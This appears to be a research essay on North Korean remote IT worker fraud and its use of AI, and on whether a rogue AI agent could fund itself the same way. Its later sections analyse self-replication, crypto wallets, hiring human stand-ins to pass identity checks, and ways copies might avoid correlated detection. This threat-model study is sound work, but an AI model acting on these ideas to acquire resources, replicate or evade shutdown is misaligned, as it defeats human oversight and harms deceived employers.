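Analysts on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI as Tradecraft* (2026) argue that the difficulty of creating believable identities once limited the schemes, but that the main limit now is how many hours a day someone can spend applying. *People, Process, Personas*, from the employment-fraud investigator Nisos, follows a group of 22 operatives who sent at least 166,893 applications in about nine months, or roughly 28 a day each. They received at least 76 job offers, about one for every 2,200 applications.

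Another team seems to have done much better. The Asia Business Daily reports that the team applied to more than 1,000 companies in just over three months and got at least nine offers, or about one for every 110 companies. Some of the difference comes from counting companies instead of applications, since workers may apply to the same company several times under different names.

AI-written applications can also be careless. One of the operatives applied to Nisos itself with a résumé that repeated the job posting almost word for word, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*. The résumé also listed software tools that didn't yet exist when he claimed to have used them.

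### Interviews

According to TechRadar, the Nisos group had more than 21,000 interviews, or about one for every eight applications. About one interview in 280 led to an offer. This suggests that AI is better at getting a candidate an interview than at helping them pass it. But most honest candidates fail interviews too, and counting several rounds for the same job as separate interviews would make the success rate look lower than it is.

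Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, published in August 2026, draws on videos that the workers made of their own calls. The workers set up a separate custom version of ChatGPT for each false identity, so that its answers would fit that person's invented past. During interviews they pasted in the interviewer's questions and read out the replies, often word for word. They did this even when ChatGPT was wrong, apparently adding a voice and a face but no judgement of their own.

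Some workers alter their faces or voices, but it is unclear in what share of interviews they do this or how often it succeeds. Fortune (2025) quotes CrowdStrike as saying that the workers "very likely" use altered video in live interviews, which could let one operator try for the same job several times. Okta has described recorded interviews in which suspected North Koreans used altered video, and Microsoft has seen workers disguise their accents with voice-changing software. OpenAI did not see the accounts in its February case study use its speech-to-speech tools.

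Sources also disagree about whether workers are moving toward face-altering tools or away from them. Taylor Monahan says better detection of altered video led workers to hire stand-ins, while the Asia Business Daily reports that workers took up face-altering tools as hiring managers got better at spotting the workers. Both may be true of different teams, because each team chooses its own methods.

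Applicants can sometimes get hired with unconvincing fake photographs. Okta followed an applicant it calls "EM", whose profile pictures didn't match each other or the photograph on his forged identity document. A company hired him anyway, then welcomed him on LinkedIn with a picture that Okta thought was even more obviously AI-generated than the others.

### Daily work

Once hired, workers do much of their work through a chatbot. Flare and IBM X-Force reconstructed the routine from workers' browsing and translation histories. A worker opens a task, translates it and asks ChatGPT how to solve it. He then translates the answer, searches the web for anything he doesn't understand and submits the code. CrowdStrike, quoted in Tom's Hardware, similarly found that workers use AI code assistants and translation tools in their daily tasks.

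Anthropic has published the most detailed breakdown of what operators ask for:

| Use of Claude | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Frontend development (the parts of a website or app that users see) | 61% |
| Scripting and general programming | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Backend development (the parts that run on servers) | 3% |

Programming made up 90 per cent of the activity. Anthropic judged that about 80 per cent of all use was consistent with having a job, so some of the programming was probably for portfolios or test assignments.

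These percentages break down what operators asked Claude to do, not their whole job. Any code an operator wrote unaided would not appear in Anthropic's records. The table also has no category for messages to colleagues, although Anthropic says the operators depended on Claude for those too.

Some of this help is with ordinary office life. In examples that Anthropic simulated, one operator asks what a smiley means and another is puzzled by a colleague's cheerful message about a picnic. These examples illustrate Anthropic's conclusion but aren't direct evidence for it. Users whom OpenAI banned asked for excuses for why an employee avoided video calls or worked strange hours. Microsoft says workers also use AI to keep the same tone across emails and chats, which would be especially useful when several people share one false identity.

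### Holding several jobs

Anthropic thinks each operator can probably now hold several jobs at once that would have been impossible to combine without AI. It did not count jobs per operator, but other evidence suggests workers use several identities. Members of the Nisos group managed between one and four identities each, and Recorded Future found one operator running at least four. Another recording shows an operator interviewing for one job with the email and chat for a second job open.

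Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* (2025) describes services that bring together many phone, email and chat accounts and use AI to translate and summarise the conversations. Okta thinks these services let a fairly small number of facilitators schedule interviews for many false identities.

AI doesn't let one person attend two meetings at once. The operators whom Recorded Future studied scheduled interviews that clashed with meetings at jobs they already had, and tended to choose the interview. In one recorded conversation, a manager praised an operator's coding but criticised his last-minute absence and poor communication. We can't tell how much of the praised code a model wrote.

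### Do AI agents apply or work on their own?

The clearest signs of automation are in job applications. Okta found facilitators signing in to services that use AI agents to fill in application forms, and to others that test a CV against employers' screening software and revise it until it scores better. Okta could see only the logins, so it inferred how facilitators used these services from what the services offer.

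There is less evidence of agents doing the job itself. In March 2026 Microsoft said it had seen hostile groups experiment with agents but not use them at large scale, mainly because agents were still unreliable and risky to operate. In the most advanced case it described, Coral Sleet, a North Korean group that it discusses alongside the IT workers, used agents to help create fake company websites, set up servers, and test and deploy malicious software. This is a long chain of tasks, but unlike the IT workers' jobs, it doesn't require satisfying the same manager for months.

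This pattern makes sense if mistakes are more serious after hiring. An agent can ruin one application in ten and lose very little, but it may lose a salary by sending one bizarre message to a manager.

North Korea's programmers cost it very little, so it would save less than an ordinary company by replacing them with agents. This may also have slowed adoption, so the schemes' limited use of agents is fairly weak evidence that agents couldn't do the work.

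Published accounts also lag behind the technology. Recorded Future's report came out in August 2026, but the applications it counted date from late 2024 and early 2025. The Nisos group's activity ended in September 2025. An analyst on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast said in March 2026 that models had become almost autonomous within the previous three months. AI probably does a larger share of the work now than in any of these cases.

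### How reliable is the evidence?

Each of these companies could see only part of what the workers were doing:

| Source | What it could see | What it could not see or did not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Requests to Claude | Work done without Claude, or the number of jobs held |
| OpenAI | Requests to its own models | The operators' nationality, or whether they succeeded |
| Okta | Which AI services facilitators signed in to | What they did there |
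| Flare and IBM X-Force | Browsing histories, translations and internal documents | How typical these workers were |
| Recorded Future | Recorded calls and work sessions | Teams outside the few it followed |
| Nisos | One group's messages and results | Other groups |

AI companies have particular trouble finding these users because a request for a better cover letter looks the same whether it comes from a North Korean worker or an honest job seeker, and neither has to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic found the workers' accounts through public reporting and information shared by other organisations, so it could easily have missed workers whom those sources didn't cover.

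AI companies' data could overstate or understate how much the workers depend on AI. A good programmer who rarely asks for help leaves few requests to study, so the accounts that companies notice may belong to unusually dependent workers. But a worker may also use one company's model for code and another's for English, and then neither company would see how much he relies on AI overall. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that hostile groups in general were increasingly using several models.

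### Can the operators really not do the work?

Flare and IBM X-Force describe more capable workers than Anthropic does. The workers they describe were trained programmers with at least moderate English, which they used for most of their internal messages. They often wrote in English first, then translated the text into Korean to check it. Someone who uses software this way, to proofread, could probably manage without it, though more slowly.

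The two companies may be describing different people. OpenAI separates the core operators from contractors who seem to have been hired to complete job applications, some of them possibly in Africa. If some of Anthropic's accounts belonged to similar contractors, their weak programming would be little evidence about the skill of North Korea's trained workforce. Anthropic may also have read too much into simple questions, since good developers often ask chatbots basic things, especially when using an unfamiliar tool.

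North Koreans were also doing these jobs before modern chatbots existed. Jin Sung-Il, for example, got his job in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The schemes can therefore work without AI, although it may allow weaker programmers to join them. Anthropic argues that this removes a bottleneck, because North Korea no longer has to train every worker for years.

The official revenue estimates show no obvious sign of such an expansion. They fell slightly in 2024, just as workers were taking up these tools. The estimates are too rough to rule out a benefit from AI, which stricter platforms may have offset, but they don't support the idea that AI had already transformed the business.

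### What the person still contributes

Even if Anthropic is right that the operators it describes needed the model, its evidence doesn't show how much of the job the model could do without them. To find that out, someone would have to remove the operator and see how long the job lasted.

The way the teams divided up jobs provides some indirect evidence. Nisos found three arrangements. In the first, an American appeared on camera while the operative did the work, and the two probably split the pay equally. In the second, the operative did both. In the third, the operative appeared on camera and paid an outsider to do the work. Paying an outsider would make little sense if a weak programmer with a chatbot could reliably do the same job. The outsiders may have used AI themselves, but the teams evidently thought a more capable person was worth paying for.

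A conversation that Recorded Future saw also suggests that at least one operator couldn't rely on ChatGPT to replace a colleague for a day, even though the operators in these teams used it heavily. During a team meeting, the operator messaged someone who appeared to be helping with his work. The helper said he would be away for his birthday and advised the operator to look for an easy assignment in the meantime.

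People also have to notice when something has gone wrong. In the cases that Flare and IBM X-Force studied, managers still had to help workers who had ChatGPT. A model can often fix an error once someone describes it properly, but a weak operator may not know what to describe. An agent with direct access to the code might do better than a weak operator with a chatbot, because it could inspect the problem itself. Some of the work that people still do in these schemes may therefore be work that AI could do.

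Nobody has measured how much of the workers' job AI already does. Researchers could start with recordings like those Recorded Future obtained, going through a week of work and marking each time the operator corrected the model, rejected its answer or handled something without it. They would also have to judge how much each intervention mattered, since changing even one line in a hundred may have prevented a mistake that would have got the operator fired.

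## Could an AI agent support itself through such work?

An AI agent that is cheap to run could cover its costs with a small fraction of the $10,000 a month that North Korean IT workers are supposed to earn. It is much less clear whether an agent could do the work well enough for employers to keep paying it. Agents can now complete a fair share of freelance projects to a professional standard, but there is little evidence that one could keep a job for months.

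### What the agent would have to pay for

The break-even condition requires an agent's expected revenue to cover five costs that Qu and colleagues list: inference (running the model), outside tools, servers and storage, fees on cryptocurrency payments, and failed attempts. Developers usually charge for inference by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. The list leaves out the facilitators' share, so the examples below subtract it from revenue.

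Breaking even is the second of four levels of independence that Qu and colleagues describe:

| Level | What the agent can do | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks on computers and accounts that a sponsor pays for | The sponsor cancels them |
| 2 | Hold its own money and cover its own costs | The host shuts down the machine or account it runs on |
| 3 | Start new copies of itself elsewhere | Others remove copies faster than it can start them |
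| 4 | Also test and change its own methods and code when conditions change | No single organisation could easily do so |

Paid work matters most for getting from level 1 to level 2.

An agent has no legal identity with which to open a bank account, so Qu and colleagues expect it to use a cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone with the right key can control. Some model providers and cloud services already accept cryptocurrency, so the agent could pay them directly. But ordinary employers pay wages into bank accounts, so the agent would need clients who pay in cryptocurrency or a facilitator to receive its pay.

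### Would the wages cover the costs?

Suppose an agent has one job that pays the workers' quota of $10,000 a month, and has to run for 160 hours to do it. Its inference bill depends enormously on the model:

- **Cheap:** Qu and colleagues cite a model that costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, or $160 a month.
- **Middling:** Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on programming tasks in Rails, a toolkit for building web applications. The 63 runs cost $75 in total and took a median of 5.4 minutes each. That is roughly $13 an hour, or $2,100 a month.
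- **Expensive:** OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 21 working days that is $50,400.

If the agent costs $C$ a month, earns $W$ when it has a job and gives a facilitator a share $f$, the proportion of months it must spend in paid work to break even is:

$$p = \frac{C}{(1-f)W}$$

In the American court cases, the facilitators' combined share reached about 14 per cent. Nisos found another arrangement in which an American appeared on camera and probably took half.

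| Monthly cost of the model | Time in work needed, 14% share | Time in work needed, 50% share |
|---|---|---|
| $160 | 2% | 3% |
| $2,100 | 24% | 42% |
| $50,400 | Six jobs at once | Ten jobs at once |

The 22 operatives whom Nisos followed received 76 offers in about nine months, or one per person every 2.6 months. If each job lasted 6.9 months, as the court records suggest, someone holding one job at a time would be employed about 73 per cent of the time. An agent with the same record would comfortably cover its costs with the cheap or mid-priced model, but not with the expensive one.

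The result therefore depends mainly on the cost of inference, which varies more than 300-fold between the models. Raising the facilitator's share from 14 to 50 per cent less than doubles the time the agent must spend working.

The expensive figure is probably far too high for an ordinary developer's job, because OpenAI's researchers work on difficult problems and may have many agents running at once. The $10,000 wage may also be too high. The North Korean team in Laos averaged about $2,100 a month per person over five years, and after a 14 per cent cut that would not quite pay for the mid-range model. An agent earning that little would have to run for fewer hours, which might be possible if it finishes most tasks in minutes.

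Prices are also falling. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). That is 20 per cent less than Fable 5.1. Nine days later IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) relayed OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 at 5 per cent of the cost. But savings that large may not extend to the work North Koreans do. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across eleven fields but called it bad at software engineering. They also thought the price of Fable 5.2 was already too high for many tasks.

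Looking for work costs money too. The Nisos group needed about 2,200 applications and 280 interviews for each offer. At five minutes each, the applications would cost about $2,400 with the middling model. Paying a human stand-in $20 per interview would add $5,600. Together that is about 15 per cent of the $55,000 that employers paid on average in Christina Chapman's case. The $20 is a guess, but the stand-ins could easily cost more than the AI that wrote the applications.

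Even an agent that meets the break-even condition on average can run out of money before its first payday. To cover its costs for the 2.6 months until its first offer, it would need about $5,500 with the middling model or about $420 with the cheap one. Qu and colleagues therefore expect an agent to keep reserves, but its first reserve seems most likely to come from a sponsor.

### How much freelance work can agents complete?

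The best test of whether agents can earn money from freelance work is probably the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs launched in October 2025. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had completed, from architectural plans and 3D models to web apps and data analysis. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, but half cost $200 or less.

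The agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators vote on each project and agree about 94 per cent of the time.

At launch the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. The most common problem was amateurish work, followed by incomplete work such as missing files or videos that ended early. In July 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the top score had reached 16.1 per cent. Claude Fable 5, the model that achieved it, now has a published score of 15.8 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent by November, compared with 21.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score rose about sixteenfold in just over a year.

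Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also gives the most that each agent could spend on a project, which allows a rough test of the break-even condition. If clients pay only for work they accept, the agent's expected revenue per project is its success rate multiplied by the price:

| Agent | Success rate | Expected revenue at the average price | Spending limit per project |
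|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $261 | $150, if unchanged |

An agent that always spent $150 would need to succeed on 24 per cent of projects, so on these figures the best agents may have passed the break-even point between July and November 2026. Most agents don't reach their spending limit, so they could break even at a lower success rate. But the calculation also assumes that they succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, which favours them. If every project paid the median price of $200, even Fable 5.2 would bring in only $83 per attempt. The calculation also assumes that clients would keep hiring a freelancer who fails most of the time.

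Qu and colleagues reply to doubts like these that an agent doesn't need to be good at everything, because it could take on only the kinds of work it does profitably and stop when there is none. In 2025 agents did best at editing audio, creating images such as logos and advertisements, writing reports and retrieving data. But clients can increasingly do these jobs themselves with AI. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less. At least half the projects in the index are in that range.

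Choosing profitable work also requires an agent to know what it does well, and current agents are poor judges of this. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators, and it overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, although anyone who opened its actual 3D model would have seen that it was crude and misshapen. Results did improve when each agent had a separate critic review its work before submission.

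The index probably understates how well agents could do a North Korean worker's job, which is mostly programming. OpenAI's *SWE-Lancer* (2025) tested models on more than 1,400 freelance software tasks for which clients had paid $1 million in total. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed tasks worth about $400,000. In September 2026 Kryukov and Petrov found that Fable 5.1 succeeded in 92 per cent of its runs on their Rails tasks. Coding tests are easier than client work, though, because their requirements are clear and don't change partway through.

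### Finishing a task and keeping a job

A developer who keeps a job for six months has to complete hundreds of tasks for the same people, remember earlier agreements and explain any delays. The Remote Labor Index tests almost none of this because it excludes projects that require direct contact with clients. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham's (2026) review for the research group Epoch AI, covers the index and two similar tests. It concludes that their tasks are so self-contained that even high scores wouldn't show an agent could do a whole job.

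OpenAI's results from using agents in its own research are closer to a test of real employment. In October 2026 the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The success rate depended heavily on the type of task. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

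A full-time developer might have 40 half-day tasks in a month. At a success rate of 46 per cent, an agent would fail about 22 of them. To have a 95 per cent chance of failing no more than two, it would need to succeed about 98 per cent of the time. These figures exaggerate the difficulty, since OpenAI's research is harder than building a company website and a remote employee can ask colleagues for help. But a manager is unlikely to put up with nearly 22 failures a month for long.

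Epoch AI has also tested models on its employees' regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch then tried six models, including those two, and none met the standard it expects of its own staff. The North Korean workers often failed to meet their employers' standards too, but they still collected several months' pay.

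In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs tested whether models could keep a business going by having them run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best model earned more on average than a human tester, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery dates or forgot orders, and rarely recovered. The models could do each separate step but struggled to stay reliable over a long period.

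Newer models are still tested on Vending-Bench. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that Fable 5 did best at its "high" effort setting, not its maximum, so more reasoning doesn't always make an agent better at running a shop.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (*Project Vend*, 2025). The shop lost money. Claude was good at finding suppliers, but it sold some goods for less than they cost and let staff talk it into discounts. The office of the company that made the model was a friendly setting, although the customers enjoyed trying to confuse it. People restocked the shelves, and the two companies could have closed the shop at any time.

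An agent might not need to keep a job for long. Suppose it takes 2.6 months to find each job, loses it after one month and still collects that month's pay. After a 14 per cent cut, it would earn $8,600 every 3.6 months, or about $2,400 a month. That covers the cost of running the middling model, but not the cost of interviews, and is 15 times the cost of running the cheap one. If a cheap model could do a month of passable work, it could support itself by being hired and fired repeatedly. But some employers would refuse to pay for bad work, and a cheap model might well not last the month.

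### Identity checks and copies

An agent that can do the work still has to get an account that can receive its pay. The UK AI Security Institute tested this and other skills in *RepliBench* (2025), which divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), installing copies on new computers, and keeping them running. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 groups.

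In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to nine groups. The models could rent computers from cloud companies and write programs that spread by copying themselves. They struggled to pass financial companies' identity checks and to set up copies of themselves that would keep running reliably. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that they were improving quickly.

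Ten attempts is generous for an identity check, since a company may block an applicant after a few suspicious failures. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success rates across its self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. But an agent that can do everything except open an account still can't get paid, so averages like these may hide the most important weakness.

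An agent might get around that weakness as the North Korean workers often do, by paying someone else to pass the check. Qu and colleagues point out that agents can already hire people online for tasks in the physical world. An agent with a facilitator might not have to pass identity verification itself, but it would depend on someone who could keep its wages.

### Agents that have earned real money

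In the documented cases, the earnings were small or unusual, and a person controlled the agent. In 2025 Luis Benavides announced on LinkedIn that an agent he had built had written and published more than 2,000 blog posts. Qu and colleagues report that it earned about $200 in a week through a publishing platform. That would pay for 200 hours of a model that costs $1 an hour, so the agent may well have broken even for the week. However, the platform presumably paid Benavides, and he could have stopped the agent at any time. One good week is also weak evidence that the earnings would continue, especially if the platform objects to mass-produced posts.

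Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet, became far richer. The BBC reported in 2025 that it had become a cryptocurrency millionaire, but it didn't make this money by working for clients. Qu and colleagues find that most agents of this kind depend on a single source of income, usually issuing meme coins, cryptocurrencies that people buy largely as a joke or a gamble. A developer built Truth Terminal and set up its accounts. Whether an agent owns the money in a cryptocurrency wallet depends, in practice, on whether anyone else has the key.

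In 2026 people have been trying more ordinary ways for agents to make money. Qu and colleagues cite users who set agents to trade or to automate freelance work. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business. In all these experiments a person chose to start the agent, so even a large profit wouldn't show that the agent could support itself without a sponsor.

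Developers have a financial reason to stay involved. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each agent keeps enough money to run itself and sends part of any surplus to a wallet it shares with its developer. They expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear before fully independent ones. The first agents to cover their own costs may therefore send part of their earnings to their developers, just as the North Korean workers send part of theirs to their government.

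## Where does the comparison with a rogue AI hold, and where does it fail?

The North Korean schemes show that people who hide their identities get paid remote work at scale. The argument that an AI could support itself the same way also depends on employers judging remote workers mainly by what reaches them over a network, and on an AI agent being able to produce the same signals and work. The premise about employers holds up fairly well, but the one about AI is much less certain, and the North Koreans have government support that an AI would lack. Even if every premise were true, an AI might not support itself, because employers may stop paying for work that an AI company sells more cheaply, or the AI may never try to earn money.

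### What the workers get from their government

A rogue AI would start without the things North Korea's IT workers rely on, including human bodies, faces and voices. North Korea picks its programmers young, trains them, sends them abroad and sets their hours. China hosts most of them and has given no sign of acting on another government's information about four of the delegations. The money passes through established launderers. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder the proceeds of IT work or cryptocurrency theft.

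A rogue AI could do without some of what North Korea's scheme requires. The company that developed the model has already paid for its training, and software doesn't need quotas or threats to keep it working. An AI might also need less laundering. North Korea has to turn wages into money that a sanctioned government can spend on weapons, while an AI mainly has to pay for computing, and some providers accept cryptocurrency.

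A rogue AI's lack of a body weakens the comparison less than one might expect, because the North Korean workers can't act in person in the United States either. A programmer in Dandong can't collect a parcel in Tennessee, so he pays somebody who can. Evan Gordenker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Gerut that workers pose as a Japanese developer and offer people about $200 a week to be the face of the developer's company in the United States. Some people upload photos of their ID within five minutes. A Maryland man, Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, pleaded guilty to charges that he let North Korean workers use his identity to get 13 jobs. Someone had approached him through a video game.

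AI agents can already hire people too. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives the examples of freelance platforms and RentAHuman, a site where people do tasks for AI agents. It argues that an agent can use a hired human to drive cars, move objects and deal with other people face to face. Christina Chapman's laptop farm began with a stranger's message on LinkedIn, which an AI could easily have written.

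The host country's protection is harder for an AI to replace. A North Korean worker in China can carry on after an employer complains, because neither the employer nor the FBI can reach him. Nobody can arrest an AI, but it always runs on somebody's computer, and the owner can switch it off. To keep running after complaints, it would need a hosting company that ignored them, or copies on many companies' computers.

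An AI would also depend on facilitators, whom prosecutors can charge. Sentences have tracked the size of a scheme more closely than what the facilitator knew about North Korea's involvement, so hosting laptops for an AI would probably be no safer legally than hosting them for North Korea. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns that responsibility becomes diffuse when a person instructs an agent and the agent instructs somebody else. That seems right for a single errand, such as collecting a parcel, but less convincing for someone who signs employment forms in a false name for two years. Prosecutions will therefore probably deter people from giving long-term help more than from running errands.

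A facilitator can also keep the wages. One Japanese facilitator who dealt with customers himself passed on only about 30 per cent of his sales revenue. North Korea can survive a greedy partner because it has many others, but a rogue AI with one facilitator and a few weeks' reserves might not.

### People who manage without a state

People who secretly hold several remote jobs make a useful comparison, because no government helps them. The best-known is Soham Parekh, a software engineer in India. In July 2025 Suhail Doshi, a founder of several technology companies, warned on X that Parekh was working for three or four start-ups at once. *Software Engineer Was Working 4 Jobs at the Same Time* (Newser, 2025) reports that Parekh admitted to as many as four. *An over-employed engineer was caught secretly working for multiple Silicon Valley startups* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the engineer and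 newsletter writer Gergely Orosz then confirmed that ten companies had hired and fired Parekh, and that eight more had interviewed and rejected him.

Parekh was very good at interviews. Arkadiy Telegin, a founder, thought he was by far the best of about 50 people he had interviewed in two weeks, and offered him $160,000 to $200,000 a year. Parekh then delivered code extremely slowly. His excuses included a flood, a power cut and a drone that had supposedly damaged his building, which was more than a thousand miles from the fighting between India and Pakistan. He never sent an invoice, so Telegin paid him nothing. Another founder paid him $2,400 for a trial week.

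Ten hires from 18 known companies is a far higher rate than that of the group Nisos followed, which received about one offer for every 280 interviews. Companies that had been fooled into hiring the man were probably more likely to contact Orosz, so his true rate is probably lower. Still, technology companies that were supposedly desperate to find good engineers repeatedly hired one man with no state behind him.

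But Parekh used his own name and face, and hid his other jobs. His CV also listed a master's degree from Georgia Tech, but the university told Nolan it could find no record of him. His success is good evidence that a person can hold several jobs at once without a state's support, but it provides little evidence about working under a false identity. An AI would face that harder problem because it has no legal identity of its own.

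It's hard to say how many people do what Parekh did. A Reddit forum for them had more than 430,000 members, according to Fortune (2025), but anyone can join, including the North Korean workers who Gordenker says look for facilitators there. *ChatGPT and its ilk are making it easier for remote workers* (Mollman, 2023) cites a survey by the job site Monster in which 37 per cent of respondents said they had more than one full-time job. That seems far too high for workers in general. Experts told Fortune (2025) that holding several jobs is legal, so these workers mostly risk dismissal rather than prison, and they need a safe haven much less than the North Koreans do.

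Paid stand-ins are closer to what an AI would need. Aidan Raney, a security investigator, posed as an American willing to help the North Koreans. He dealt with three or four workers who all called themselves Ben. They invented jobs for his CV, altered his headshot and sent his details to recruiters. In one interview, they typed answers on his screen while the recruiter spoke to a real American with a real history. Fortune reports that the scheme worked. Raney did not need to know who was typing, or whether it was a person.

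Stand-ins like Raney worked for a state's employees, so their cases aren't evidence of what happens without a state. Pindrop considered nearly 60 of its applicants fake for each one it linked to North Korea. Most of the fake applicants presumably had no government behind them, but nobody has reported how many of them get hired anywhere. State backing is probably not essential for getting a first job under a false identity, but it may matter a lot more for keeping thousands of such jobs going for years.

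### What employers notice

Many managers of remote staff seem to care mainly about the work. According to Mollman, the investor Kevin O'Leary said in 2023 that he didn't really care when people did a task as long as they finished it on time. Roger Grimes of KnowBe4 told Gerut that executives at deceived companies sometimes called the North Koreans their best employees.

Public warnings have helped less than one might hope. The US agencies described the whole scheme in May 2022 and have issued dozens of warnings since, but the Nisos group still got dozens of job offers in 2025. Jared Hudson, Nisos's chief technology officer, told NBC News that when one of the group's members applied to Nisos itself, he recognised the fraud within minutes. An interviewer who knows the signs can evidently spot some false applicants very quickly, but most interviewers are looking for a good developer and don't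 expect fraud.

Calls and code were enough to get Parekh a trial, but the founders who hired him expected to meet him before offering anything permanent. Marcus Lowe had agreed with him on five days of work in the office, and saw him there for one. Telegin was going to sign a full-time contract only when Parekh reached San Francisco. Another founder decided not to keep him after it became clear that he couldn't move to the United States. An AI would have to pay someone to turn up, or look for companies that never ask to meet their workers. The hundreds of employers whose laptops sat in Chapman's house suggest that there are plenty of such companies.

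Parekh's work also gave him away when Lowe looked at his public GitHub profile and saw that he had contributed code to another start-up in San Francisco. An impostor who does the job can easily deceive managers who judge people by output, but one who doesn't will find it much harder. So for an AI, doing good work would probably matter more than having a good disguise.

### An employee that can copy itself

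Parekh was limited by the number of hours he could work. He claimed to work 140 hours a week without help from AI tools or junior engineers, according to Information Age. North Korean operators have a similar problem when an interview for one job clashes with a meeting at another. An AI agent doesn't sleep, and one copy of it could attend the interview while another attended the meeting.

Copying can also be very easy. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay about agents such as OpenClaw, explains that a few text files define such an agent, so it can copy itself by copying those files, without stealing the weights of the model it runs on. But every copy then relies on a model that somebody else operates, and the operator can cut off the copy's access.

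Working longer hours won't help an agent that does the job badly, and even the best agents still fail most freelance projects in tests. Staying hidden is a separate skill from doing the job. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it very robust. In June, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) added that agents did significantly worse on challenges that required stealth, strategic judgement or a good model of an opponent, all of which a hidden employee could need.

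That evidence probably overstates how hard it would be to fool an ordinary employer. METR considered whether agents could hide from an AI company that was investigating them, but most employers never investigate a developer who completes the work. Models have also improved since March.

Copies of one AI model might be easier to detect than the North Korean workers, because their habits might vary much less. The workers do share some habits. Researchers who studied their leaked files found that they liked exclamation marks, heart emojis and the Minions cartoons. But thousands of people still differ in how they write and code. An investigator who learned to recognise one copy of a model could then look for the others.

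Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance every month of revealing a shared habit, and that this exposes all the copies at once. With $N$ copies, the chance of exposure in a given month is:

$$p = 1 - (1 - 0.01)^N$$

A single copy would last 100 months on average. With 20 copies, $p$ is about 18 per cent, and the group would last about five and a half months. Together, the 20 copies would do about 110 months of work, hardly more than the 100 months from a single copy. On these assumptions, copying helps an AI earn its money sooner but barely increases the total.

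This also complicates Qu and colleagues' condition for survival, which is that new copies appear faster than others can remove them. The condition is a good guide if people find copies one at a time. But if one discovery can expose them all, a group could meet the condition for months and then lose every copy at once.

The assumption that one discovery exposes every copy is extreme, though. An agent could run its copies on several models, or have each one write in a different style. Employers are also slow to tell each other what they know. Doshi fired Parekh in his first week, and a year later Parekh was still getting jobs under his own name. That changed only after a public post, to which other founders quickly replied with similar stories. A few said he was still on their payroll.

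Hidden workers can also learn from being caught. Some recruiters began asking candidates to insult Kim Jong Un, expecting the request to fluster a North Korean. In August 2025 a researcher known as SttyK told a security conference that the workers had learned about the trick and it no longer worked. An AI could send a correction like that to all its copies at once, so their shared design would help them recover as well as make them easier to find.

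### Buying the same work openly

By the time an AI agent can do a remote developer's job, AI companies will presumably be selling agents that can do it too. A commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, an online essay about agents that fund themselves, argues that a lone agent would have to compete with corporate agents that have existing customers and cheaper computing, storage and electricity. On this view, any company could start up a new AI worker for less than the lone agent needs to keep running.

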